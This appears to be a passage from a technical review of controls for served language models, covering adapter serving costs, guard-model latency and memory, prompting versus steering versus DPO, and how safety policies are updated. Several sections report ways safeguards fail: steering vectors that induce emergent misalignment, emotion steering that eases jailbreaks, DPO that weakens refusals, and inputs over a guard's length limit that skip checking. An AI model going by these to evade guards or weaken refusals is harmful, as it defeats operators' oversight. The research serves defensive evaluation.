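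With both remedies, throughput was 2.56 times that of vLLM on the 3B model and 3.02 times on the 7B model. Average accuracy on mathematics, database queries, and medical and science questions fell by 1.82 percentage points, or 2.89 per cent of the original. StepTrim should account for all of this loss, but it added only 10 and 24 per cent to the throughput GridTrim had already achieved.

StepTrim is also a poor fit for adapters that enforce a safety policy. Li and colleagues did not test refusals, and a base model that takes over partway through an answer may continue a harmful response that the adapter would have stopped, a problem GridTrim doesn't have.

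It is unclear how often a live server would see 128 adapters in one batch. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) surveyed 62 systems for serving many adapters and found no public record of language-model traffic that shows which adapter each request used. The main experiments used a median of 20 adapters. Li and colleagues spread requests evenly over 128 copies of four trained adapters. When they sent about 80 per cent of requests to 24 of the copies, ordinary vLLM ran faster and LoRazor's advantage fell to 2.05 and 2.24 times. Real traffic is probably uneven too, since Kliukovkin found that 1 per cent of public adapters receive 30 per cent of downloads.

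The overhead is much lower with few adapters. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports no significant slowdown from switching among three adapters on Qwen3-8B. A single user can still notice a delay, because even one adapter adds operations that take time. *EpiLoRA* (2026) measures 1.9 to 3.0 ms of extra GPU time per token in this case on an H100 with three common engines. Its own method combines the adapter's work with the base model's multiplications and adds 0.4 ms, but the advantage shrinks as a batch mixes more adapters.

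Published speed-ups are hard to compare. Kliukovkin found that 27 papers used "vLLM" as a baseline, but the name covered five set-ups, including merged copies and the base model without adapters. The reported gains ranged from a few per cent to 57.9 times. LoRazor used vLLM's current method for serving adapters as its baseline, so its figures are more relevant to an operator today than comparisons with merged copies.

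### A separate prompt cache for every adapter

Because an adapter changes a prompt's keys and values, vLLM includes the adapter's identity in the cache fingerprint and never shares a cached system prompt between adapters. Each adapter therefore needs its own cached copy. For Llama-3.1-8B, a 500-token system prompt takes 65.5 MB per adapter, nearly as much as a rank-16 adapter. With 128 adapters, the copies take 8.4 GB. The first request for each adapter also waits while the model processes the prompt again. LoRazor's measurements leave out both effects because Li and colleagues turned prefix caching off.

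In *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, Rajput (2026) had the base model process the prompt once, then had two adapters for Qwen3-1.7B generate answers from its cache, even though each adapter would have computed a different one. With a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, the first token arrived after 30 ms instead of 486 ms, not counting the 417 ms the base model took to fill the cache.

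But the answers got worse. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 54.4 to 49.8 per cent, and the score for answering questions about a 2,000-token text fell from 69.4 to 62.8. The size of the loss is uncertain, because with a second training run of the mathematics adapter accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, and some of the original loss came from answers that reached the length limit. The mathematics answers also became longer, so they took more time to finish even though they started sooner.

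Activated LoRA avoids the problem by using adapters that take effect only after a particular sequence of tokens. Tokens before that sequence have the same keys and values as in the base model, so all adapters can reuse them without error. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes a version for vLLM in which the base model can also reuse cached blocks computed for an adapter's request. An operator cannot convert an existing DPO adapter into an Activated LoRA adapter and has to train a new one.

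### A guard model's queue

A guard model has its own weights, so its requests cannot join the protected model's batch and must wait in a separate queue. If the server checks both prompts and responses, each exchange adds two requests to that queue.

A guard model that outputs a single label spends nearly all its time in prefill, which already keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. Chen and colleagues found that prefill time grows in proportion to the number of requests in a batch, whereas decode time hardly grows at first. Batching therefore adds much less capacity for a guard model than for a chatbot.

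When a guard model is near full load, a request can spend longer in the queue than in the check itself. Suppose each check takes 20 ms, the guard model handles one at a time, and requests arrive at random. Queueing theory gives an average wait of 10 ms at 25 checks per second and 90 ms at 45. A real guard model handles several checks together, but waiting times still rise steeply as it nears capacity.

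*Persona Guardrail*, the system at Uber, shows how a guard model behaves over a range of loads. Its guard model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The measurements are for one accelerator:

| Requests per second | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 50 | 19 to 25 ms | 57 to 61 ms | 77 to 104 ms |

The slowest 1 per cent of calls took more than 100 ms at 30 requests per second. The 90th percentile hardly changed with load, so the gap between it and the median probably comes from longer prompts or cache misses. The rise in the 99th percentile is more likely due to queueing. The accelerator was less than 65 per cent busy throughout, so the test did not reach the accelerator's full capacity. The times exclude the network and the rest of the application.

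A limit of 4,096 tokens per check helps keep these times low. The system rejects longer inputs, which made up 2.1 per cent of production traffic, before they reach the GPU. An operator has to decide what to do with these exchanges. Blocking them would probably affect more legitimate users than the guard model's false blocks, since Uber reports a false-block rate below 1 per cent. Letting them through would allow an attacker to avoid the check by writing a longer prompt.

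A faster guard model may need more memory. In Uber's comparison, the 30B model had a median latency of 95 ms, while the 8B version of Qwen3 took 170 ms because, unlike the 30B model, it uses all its weights for every token. But the 30B model takes up about 30 GB even at one byte per weight, so it is better suited to a GPU of its own.

One guard model can also enforce many policies without adapters. Uber gives each agent its own lists of allowed and blocked requests and puts them in the guard model's prompt. Checks for different agents use the same weights and can share a batch, although each policy needs its own cached prompt.

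### Sharing an 80 GB GPU

Suppose an operator runs Llama-3.1-8B on one 80 GB GPU and lets the engine use 72 GB. The weights take 16 GB and intermediate results take 2 GB, which leaves 54 GB for KV caches. Each request has 2,000 tokens of its own, which take 0.26 GB, and all requests share a 500-token system prompt. The GPU can hold about 206 requests at once.

An 8B guard model takes 16 GB for its weights and another 2 GB for intermediate results. It also needs 2.1 GB of KV cache to check 16 texts of 1,000 tokens at once. The GPU now has room for only 129 requests to the protected model, 37 per cent fewer. The same calculation for other arrangements gives:

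| Added to the GPU | Memory left for requests | Requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.9 GB | 206 |
| 16 active rank-16 adapters | 51.6 GB | 197 |
| 8B guard model, one byte per weight | 41.8 GB | 160 |
| Second full 8B model | 35.9 GB | 137 |
| 128 active rank-16 adapters | 34.9 GB | 133 |
| 8B guard model, two bytes per weight | 33.8 GB | 129 |

The rows with adapters include a separate copy of the system prompt for each adapter. A few adapters use little memory, but 128 use about as much as the larger guard model.

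Throughput falls by a smaller percentage than the number of requests, because the GPU has fewer caches to read at each step. At 3.3 TB per second, reading the weights and caches takes 21.2 ms for 206 requests and 15.1 ms for 129. Maximum throughput therefore falls by 12 per cent, from about 9,700 to 8,500 tokens per second.

The guard model's computation adds to this loss. If answers average 1,000 tokens, a server generating 8,500 tokens per second handles 8.5 exchanges and makes 17 guard calls per second, two per exchange. The guard models timed earlier on an H100 took 22 to 28 ms per call. If each call occupied the GPU for 25 ms, the guard model would use over 40 per cent of the GPU's time. Batching the calls would reduce this somewhat, but users would still notice slower answers.

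An operator with more than one GPU can reserve one for the guard model. Two GPUs hold 258 requests if both also run a guard model, but only 206 if one is reserved for it. With three GPUs, reserving one raises capacity from 387 requests to 412, and the protected model no longer shares computing time with the guard model.

However, one guard GPU may not be enough when answers are short. At 21.2 ms per token, a 1,000-token answer takes about 21 seconds, so 412 requests in progress produce about 39 guard calls per second, within the range Uber tested. If answers average 300 tokens, the same number of requests in progress produces about 130 calls per second, more than twice the highest rate in Uber's test.

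## How precisely does each method control behaviour?

Precise control covers which behaviour changes, how strongly, for whom, and at which point in a response. For example, an online tutoring service that wants its model to sound more formal may want to change the tone without changing the explanations, and to make answers only slightly more formal. It may also want the change to apply only to adult learners, and to leave quotations and code alone.

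| Method | Which behaviour | How strongly | For whom | At which moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Anything the operator can describe | Words such as "slightly" | Each request | Whole response, unevenly from token to token |
| Activation steering | Traits with a working steering vector | Continuous steering strength α | Each request | Any token |
| Classifier | Categories in its policy | Allow or block | Each request | Before the response or at any token |
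| DPO, separate adapter | Whatever sets preferred responses apart | Fixed by training | Each request | Whole response, often mainly its opening |
| DPO, merged weights | Whatever sets preferred responses apart | Fixed by training | Everyone on the server | Whole response, often mainly its opening |

A classifier's threshold determines how many exchanges the server blocks, but it does not control how much an answer changes. DPO gives the model a broad disposition, because training strengthens whatever distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones, including features that nobody chose. Only steering lets the operator continuously adjust the strength of a change in behaviour while the model runs. This is useful if the target behaviour changes predictably with the setting and other behaviour stays the same, but experiments have found problems with both.

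### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or code with syntax errors, from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, the methods that need training data had 144 examples, half of which contained the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept.

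Each model then answered ordinary requests while one of the methods pushed it towards the concept. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the request ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so an answer that ignores the request scores 0 even if it expresses the concept. The team tried 14 steering strengths on half of the requests, chose the best one for each concept, and measured the result on the other half.

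The table averages the results for two layers of each model. The last column gives the probability that a method scores a text containing the concept higher than one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Control score, 2B | Control score, 9B | Detecting the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| Supervised LoRA adapter | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
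| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Weights of a linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Prompting did much better on the larger model than on the smaller one, but the steering vectors did not improve. ReFT-r1, the best steering method, trains one vector both to detect the concept and to make the model write the example responses.

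Detecting a concept well did little to help produce it. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering vectors. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.70 to 0.92, but the control score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. An operator who has an accurate activation probe therefore cannot assume that adding its weights to the hidden state will control the same behaviour.

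Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that these results understate how well sparse autoencoders perform. When they used supervised data to select and label the features, autoencoders improved greatly and came close to LoRA's score on the benchmark, though LoRA scored well below prompting.

### Comparisons that include DPO

Nie and colleagues tested DPO, which AxBench did not, alongside supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and steering. They tried to weaken one human value at a time in three models with seven or eight billion weights, starting from 594 short statements that express ten values. SFT trained the model to rate statements of the target value 1 out of 6 and to keep its usual ratings for the rest. For DPO and steering, a language model wrote an opposite of each statement. DPO trained the model to prefer the opposites for the target value, and the steering vector came from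 the same pairs of statements and opposites.

The test used 2,838 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. In one, a person who has just got out of debt refuses to lend money to a struggling friend. A model that gives less weight to financial security should be more likely to blame the writer. The measure, probability gain, rises when probability moves from the verdict that fits the value to the opposite verdict. Moving 10 percentage points gives a gain of 20 per cent.

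| Method | Falcon3 7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.08% | 10.58% | 18.50% |
| DPO | 1.13% | −3.59% | 0.29% |
| Steering attention outputs | 0.09% | 0.72% | 1.18% |
| Steering whole layers | −0.75% | 0.96% | −0.41% |

Only SFT clearly changed the verdicts. It was fairly selective. On new survey statements, ratings of the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, while ratings of other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6. However, the test may have favoured SFT, because SFT training involved giving short answers from a fixed set, as the verdicts also required, whereas DPO training involved only preferring one statement to another.

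Even SFT failed for conformity, which the model rated lower in the survey without judging the posts accordingly. Most of the conformity statements in the training data were about restraint and following rules. When Nie and colleagues rewrote them to describe active choices, the gain became positive in all three models, rising from −3.58 to 3.55 per cent in Falcon3. Whether the change reached behaviour outside the survey therefore depended on how the training data was worded.

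Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared the methods on emotions. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the open-ended tests, GPT-4o labelled the emotion in the model's text. In the multiple-choice test, the model picked its current emotion from a list. Fluency is scored from 1 to 5.

| Method | Intended emotion, open-ended | Intended emotion, multiple choice | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
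| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Prompt without examples, medium intensity | 74.6% | 100% | 4.9 |
| Steering two middle layers | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Steering all layers strongly | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 |

Steering every layer produced more emotional text than any prompt, but the text was much less fluent. Steering two middle layers did about as well as a plain instruction, with slightly worse fluency.

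The methods rank differently on control over intensity. Asking for a slight emotion in the prompt produced about as much of it as asking for an intense one. With steering, the emotion grew steadily as the steering strength increased. The effect of SFT also grew smoothly with more training steps, but the effect of DPO changed unpredictably. For extraversion, a prompt with examples pushed nearly every answer in one behavioural test to the maximum score of 5. Steering a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on that test and on a measure of writing style.

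Models trained with DPO or SFT did well on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire but poorly when they had to show the trait in open-ended text. An operator who tests a change only by asking the model about itself may therefore overestimate the change's effect.

These two studies are a weak basis for ranking DPO in general. The original method trains on pairs of the model's own responses, which neither study did. The emotion study also used different data for DPO and SFT, and trained DPO for 128 steps but SFT for 2,048. The results still suggest that a small set of ready-made pairs is a poor way to teach a model one narrow trait.

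### How far the dial turns

The useful range of steering strengths can be small. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, with strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. As the strength increased, the trait score typically rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while relevance and coherence fell throughout.

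Success also depended on the kind of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a general disposition but cannot supply the knowledge that a role requires. However, a prompt was enough to bring out that knowledge, so the model already had it. The result shows only that one vector at one layer did not retrieve it, and they note that other layers might work better.

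Steering scored an average of 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompting scored about 80 and about 88. If these averages, which cover all trials, include the highest steering strengths, steering would score higher than this at a well-chosen strength.

A wider separation between the positive and negative examples did not predict a higher trait score (the correlation was −0.045), so failure was hard to predict from the steering vector itself. Using more examples did help, because the operator could then steer harder before quality collapsed.

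*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the right steering strength varies. They generated 1.4 million answers from three small instruction-tuned models, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and two ways of finding the vector. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the steering was too weak to show the concept, successful, or so strong that the answer no longer addressed the prompt coherently.

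Steering succeeded in only 11 to 23 per cent of attempts, depending on the model and the vector. These rates include strengths that are obviously too low or too high, so an operator who tunes the strength should do better. The harder problem is that the range of strengths that works varies. For some concepts it was wide, while for others a small increase took the model from no visible effect to broken text. The prompt also affected the range, though less than the concept did. On two of the models, vectors from a linear probe needed strengths about 20 times those of difference-of-means vectors. A slider that lets users adjust the strength therefore needs separate calibration for each concept and model.

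Steering produced surface features such as emojis or capital letters in 7 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with 13 to 30 per cent for conversational behaviour such as asking a clarifying question. Bas and Novak found instead that style cues reached some of the highest trait scores, although capital letters often did badly in their study too. The studies measure different things, and a behaviour can reach a high score but only within a very narrow range of steering strengths. A prompt is the safer first choice for formatting.

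Fan and colleagues also built a predictor to tell early whether steering will be too weak, successful or too strong. It lets the steered model write up to six tokens, runs the unsteered model over the same text, and feeds the differences in hidden states to a set of decision trees. With difference-of-means vectors, its F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes, was about 0.80 for concepts in its training data and 0.72 for new ones. This is accurate enough to greatly reduce the computation needed to find a good strength, since most poor settings can be rejected after a few tokens, without generating a full answer and having a judge score it, but the predictor would still misjudge many individual answers on a live service.

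### Adding a topic and removing a habit

Most of these tests involve adding something to the answer. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) also tests removal. It compares prompting, SFT and three kinds of steering on four models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. In the first task, the models had to bring one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, into answers to requests like "Describe a place". In the second, they had to avoid toxic language after prompts designed to provoke it.

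Prompting and SFT were better than steering at adding a concept. Steering could add one in the base models, but it often made the text less fluent. One steered model repeated, "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." In the instruction-tuned models, steering barely raised the concept score above that of the unsteered model, and the answers stayed fluent because they hardly changed.

This would be a serious limitation if it held for steering in general, because nearly all deployed chatbots are instruction-tuned. Other results suggest it doesn't. Banayeeanzade and colleagues successfully steered emotions in an instruction-tuned Llama, and the models in AxBench were also instruction-tuned. The difference may come from the vectors, which Macocco and colleagues built from plain sentences about each concept rather than from a chat model's answers to requests. An operator should at least build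 and test the vector on the chat format the service uses.

The ranking reversed for toxicity, with all three kinds of steering reducing it more than prompting or SFT did, although steering was again less effective on the instruction-tuned models. The prompts in this task pushed the model towards toxic output, so a written instruction had to counteract the user's text. The result covers only one behaviour and fairly simple instructions, but it is the clearest case here of steering outperforming a prompt.

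The study also found that perplexity, a common check for damaged text, is unreliable. Perplexity is low when a second model can easily predict the text, and endless repetition is very easy to predict. Across these experiments, perplexity therefore had no correlation with the judge's fluency scores. The share of distinct words in an answer had a correlation of 0.81 with those scores and takes almost no computation, so an operator could use it to catch steering that is too strong.

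### Side effects

A side effect can come from the trait itself or from the method that produces it. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered Llama towards joy, the model refused fewer harmful requests, was easier to jailbreak and showed more bias. Prompting the model for joy also made it easier to jailbreak, so steering was not the only cause. Anger made the model's language more toxic, but the model also became slightly better at protecting private information. A test of whether the model sounds joyful or angry would not detect these side effects.

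*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more severe effect. Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas, which is called emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues tested whether a steering vector can also cause it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same programming requests, and averaged the differences between their hidden states. They then added the resulting vectors to the original model.

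The original model gave almost no harmful answers to the test requests. With the vectors added, it gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories, from disinformation to malware, and did so more often overall than the fine-tuned model. The steered model's answers also contained less stray code, so the source of the problem would be harder to spot. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects. The rate of harmful answers rose with the steering strength, then fell as the text became incoherent.

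These vectors came from models that harmful training had already changed, so the experiment does not show that a formality vector built from ordinary pairs would do the same. But a harmless aim does not guarantee that a vector is safe. Cao and colleagues cite studies in which even random vectors weakened refusals, and in which vectors meant to enforce formats such as JSON made jailbreaks more successful. They also cite a study in which the effects mostly stayed within a single area. The practical response is to repeat the safety tests for every new vector, at the strength the service will use.

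DPO can have equally broad side effects, such as the rise in sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 and the loss of refusals in Llama-3-8B-Instruct described earlier. They are harder to manage in one respect, because the operator cannot reduce the effect of the training for a particular request.

A classifier's mistakes are easier to contain. A false alarm blocks one exchange without changing the model's other answers. At Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, the classifier would block about one request in 2,000. The operator can count and review these cases, whereas a slight change in every answer may go unnoticed until someone tests for it. However, a classifier can only block a borderline answer or let it through; it cannot make the answer slightly more cautious.

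### Newer methods that narrow the gap

The low scores in AxBench came partly from using a single layer and a simple way of finding the vector. Heyman and Vandeputte tested several versions of their prompt-imitating method on the 9B version of Gemma 2, and the results show which changes helped:

| Steering trained to imitate a prompt | AxBench score |
|---|---|
| One layer, constant strength | 0.903 |
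| One layer, strength set for each token | 0.900 |
| All layers, constant strength | 1.053 |
| All layers, strength set for each token | 1.120 |
| Prompting, for comparison | 1.075 |

Most of the improvement over older vectors came from imitating the prompt and from steering every layer. Setting the strength for each token helped only when all layers were steered, but in that case it was enough to outperform prompting. On the 2B model, the full method scored 0.871 and prompting scored 0.731, but the full method's answers were noticeably less relevant to the request.

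The method also outperformed prompting at making models evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, slightly on two Llama models and clearly on Qwen2.5-7B. These comparisons held the coherence of the answers equal, so incoherent text does not explain the result.

Activation steering had difficulty with precise instructions. On a test of formatting rules, the best steered version of Gemma 2 9B followed 71.9 per cent of the rules, while the prompted model followed 85.7 per cent. Some rules include a number, such as a request for three sections, and a vector for "use sections" cannot specify how many. Combining steering with a prompt raised the result to 93.1 per cent, but it made answers less coherent on some other models.

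*DIAL* (2026), published in October, describes a method designed to give the dial a consistent meaning. It defines the desired strength through two probabilities for each possible next token: $\pi_{\text{base}}$, without an instruction, and $\pi_{\text{prompted}}$, with one. At level α, the target is

$$\pi_\alpha \propto \pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{prompted}}^{\,\alpha}$$

Suppose a model starts an answer with "Hark" 1 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent when the prompt asks for Shakespearean language. If all other openings count as one alternative, the target probability of "Hark" is about 3 per cent at α = 0.5, 10 per cent at α = 1 and 55 per cent at α = 2. Whatever the instruction, α = 1 corresponds to putting it in an ordinary prompt.

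Computing this target directly requires running the model twice for every token. DIAL instead trains a small network to edit the hidden states of one layer and approximate the target in a single run. Training covers levels from 0.5 to 2, so the network learns from intermediate strengths, whereas ordinary steering data contain only examples with the trait either present or absent. The network takes the instruction as text and can handle new instructions without further training. In vLLM, the steered model kept 96 to 99 per cent of its normal throughput.

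For new concepts, the judges' score for the concept's presence rose smoothly from 0.20 at α = 0.5 to 1.42 at α = 2. An ordinary prompt scored 1.29. Prompting for a particular level of the concept did not give this kind of control.

Steering and prompting have almost the same overall scores on AxBench. *DIAL* reports 1.059 for steering (α = 2) and 1.049 for prompting on the benchmark's 500 concepts, and 1.036 and 1.060 on another 100. Both differences are smaller than the gap between *DIAL*'s 1.049 for prompting and the 1.075 in Wu and colleagues' original test. Combining prompting and steering (α = 1) raised the scores to 1.198 on the 500 concepts and 1.218 on the other 100.

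DIAL alone was much worse than prompting at following instructions that a program can check. Gemma 2 9B followed 53.8 per cent of these instructions with DIAL at α = 2, compared with 72.8 per cent with an ordinary prompt. Combining the prompt with DIAL at α = 1 raised Gemma's score to 76.9 per cent and improved five of the six models tested. The other, Qwen2.5-7B, fell slightly from 72.3 to 71.9 per cent. At α = 2, Qwen2.5-7B got better at instructions about particular words but worse at those about the length or format of the whole response.

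## What does it take to update or undo each control?

Suppose a company runs a general assistant on Llama-3.1-8B, and a new consumer law that takes effect tomorrow means the assistant must refuse to write fake customer reviews. It should still help people review things they have bought and help shop owners recognise fakes.

Whichever control the company uses, someone has to write down the rule and collect test requests that it forbids and test requests that it allows. The number of requests limits what a test can prove. If the assistant refuses all of 150 forbidden requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 2 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). To show that it wrongly refuses fewer than one harmless request in 1,000, the company needs to test about 3,000 harmless requests with no mistakes. Adding a sentence to the system prompt takes a minute, but the new prompt needs the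 same tests. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) points out that the speed of changing moderation rules in a prompt depends on writing, evaluating and trialling the new wording.

| Control | New data, besides tests | Training | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None | None | Edit the system prompt |
| Guard model that reads a policy | None | None | Edit the policy |
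| Ordinary classifier | Thousands of labelled texts | Retrain the classifier | Set the threshold and load the new version |
| Steering vector | From about 100 pairs to 3,000 texts | Average hidden states, then choose layer and strength | Load the vector |
| DPO, separate adapter | Preference pairs | Train the adapter | Load the adapter |
| DPO, merged weights | Preference pairs | Train and merge | Load a new 16 GB model |

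### Retraining a classifier or editing its policy

An ordinary classifier learns from labelled texts rather than from the policy itself, so a new rule requires new labels. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers build such classifiers from thousands of examples and have to retrain them whenever the policy changes. Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, estimate that retraining typically takes weeks for a classifier for adverts with images and video.

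Synthetic examples can shorten the wait for training data. The system that Ahmed, Qin and Huang built at Meta summarises each advert as text, and a second model judges the summary. A language model can then write misleading versions of legitimate adverts, so the second model can learn a policy before anyone has found a real violation. Trained on these synthetic violations, the second model came within 0.2 per cent of the F1 score it reached with real ones. The company could generate fake-review requests in the same way, though the experiment covered only one advertising policy.

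A guard model that reads its policy as text needs no retraining to apply a new rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released with open weights in October 2025, takes a policy and a text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. It grew out of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI can change that tool's policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier, and it often launches a new model with strict policies, then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Safety reasoning can use a lot of compute, as much as 16 per cent of the total in some launches.

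Smaller guard models need less computing power for such checks. The model in *CoPE* (2025) is about 1 per cent of the size of the largest general models and runs on a single GPU. *Jev-Guard* (2026) arranges policies in an editable tree, finds the branch that applies and then checks the text against it. The two steps take 240 ms on average, and the system classified 93.72 per cent of 7,033 test cases correctly. In *Case as Judge* (2026), the operator changes the policy by updating a library of example cases.

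With this kind of guard model, the company could write the rule in the morning, test it by lunchtime, score live traffic in the afternoon without blocking anything, and turn on blocking at midnight.

### Does the guard model follow the new policy?

Older guard models accept custom rules but apply them badly. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 543 conversations with rules that were not in the training data for its own guard model, including business rules such as "do not give discounts". Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 13.1. The paper's own 8B model, trained partly on invented policies, scored 73.1, slightly ahead of GPT-4o mini at 70.1. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.82 per cent accuracy on the same benchmark for a newer 4B model that judges agents' actions. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, so these results do not show which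 of the two papers' models is better.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for texts judged under several policies at once. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got every policy right for 46.3 per cent of texts, and Safety Reasoner did so for 52.2 per cent. This measure is strict, since a model that judged each policy correctly 90 per cent of the time would get all of seven policies right only 48 per cent of the time if its errors were independent. On two public moderation datasets, the larger model's F1 scores were 82.9 and 79.3. OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

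Long policies with exceptions are much harder. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second has about 29, some of which create exceptions or extra conditions for others. The third has a similar structure but uses invented terms that the model must learn from the policy. An answer counts as correct only if it names exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, about six on average.

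| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

These figures understate how often the guard model would act correctly for an operator who only needs to allow or block a text, because that decision does not require the exact list. The improvement from 2.0 to 42.3 per cent suggests that the company could check the fake-review rule and its exceptions in a separate call, instead of adding them to a long policy. This adds one guard call per text. The tests should include quoted and negated wording, because a common error was to match keywords without checking who made a claim or whether the speaker denied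 it.

Editing a safety classifier's policy does not always change its verdicts. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Hoover and colleagues' 8B guard model switched to "safe" in only 36 per cent of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model, did so in 64 per cent, or 82 per cent when it reasoned first. Reordering the rules lowered the guard model's accuracy from 81.7 to 74.2 per cent. The guard model apparently relied partly on general ideas of harm from its training and on the position of the rules.

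One remedy, used by both *CoPE* and *SingGuard* (2026), is to train the model on the same text under different policies that require different verdicts. Li and colleagues instead train their guard model to name the broken rule and to reason in ten internal steps rather than in written text. Their 4B model averaged 84.5 per cent accuracy and ran about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. Before relying on any of these guard models, the company can run the deletion test on its own policy.

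### A vector or an adapter for the new category

In *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) make a separate steering vector for each category of harm. In their larger experiment, they averaged the model's attention activations over 1,500 unsafe texts from one category, did the same for 1,500 harmless texts, and took the difference. The harmless texts did not have to be on the same topics as the unsafe ones. At 20,000 tokens per second, a GPU can process 3,000 texts of 200 tokens in 30 seconds, so nearly all the time goes into collecting texts and testing layers and strengths. Fewer examples may be enough. Ostermann and colleagues cite a study in which results stopped improving after 80 to 100 contrasting pairs.

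The results depended heavily on the model. With Llama-3-8B, unsafe answers fell from 80.1 to 0.67 per cent for child abuse and from 85.3 to 3.3 per cent for terrorism and organised crime. With Llama-2-7B, they fell only from 80.3 to 58 per cent for child abuse and from 82.7 to 48 per cent for terrorism and organised crime. Each test used 150 to 200 prompts, so 0.67 per cent is probably a single unsafe answer, and the true rate could be about 3 per cent. The steered Llama-3-8B was also less coherent in both categories.

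These vectors are a poor fit for the new law. They steer the model towards a harmless answer on the same topic instead of a refusal, so the assistant might write a milder fake review. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that the method is not reliable enough to be the only safeguard. Conditional steering suits the task better. If the company already has a refusal vector, it needs only a new condition vector to detect requests for fake reviews.

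For DPO, the company can use fake reviews written by its own model as the rejected responses and write refusals as the preferred ones. It also needs pairs in which the helpful answer is preferred, or the model may learn to refuse all requests about reviews. There is no standard number of pairs for a new category. One training pass over 2,000 pairs, at 400 tokens per response including the prompt, takes about four minutes on an H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations per second.

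Testing takes longer because new weights can change any answer. DPO can even weaken refusals, as it did in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The company therefore has to repeat all its safety and ability tests, and a one-day deadline leaves little time to retrain the model if it fails.

### Replacing the base model

A few months later, the company replaces Llama-3.1-8B with a newer model. If the old steering vector has the wrong number of entries, the server reports an error. A vector of the right size is more dangerous because it can have the wrong effect without causing an error. In the formality example, suppose the new model stores the same two numbers in the opposite order. Formality is now (−1, 2), so adding the old vector (2, −1) makes answers more casual.

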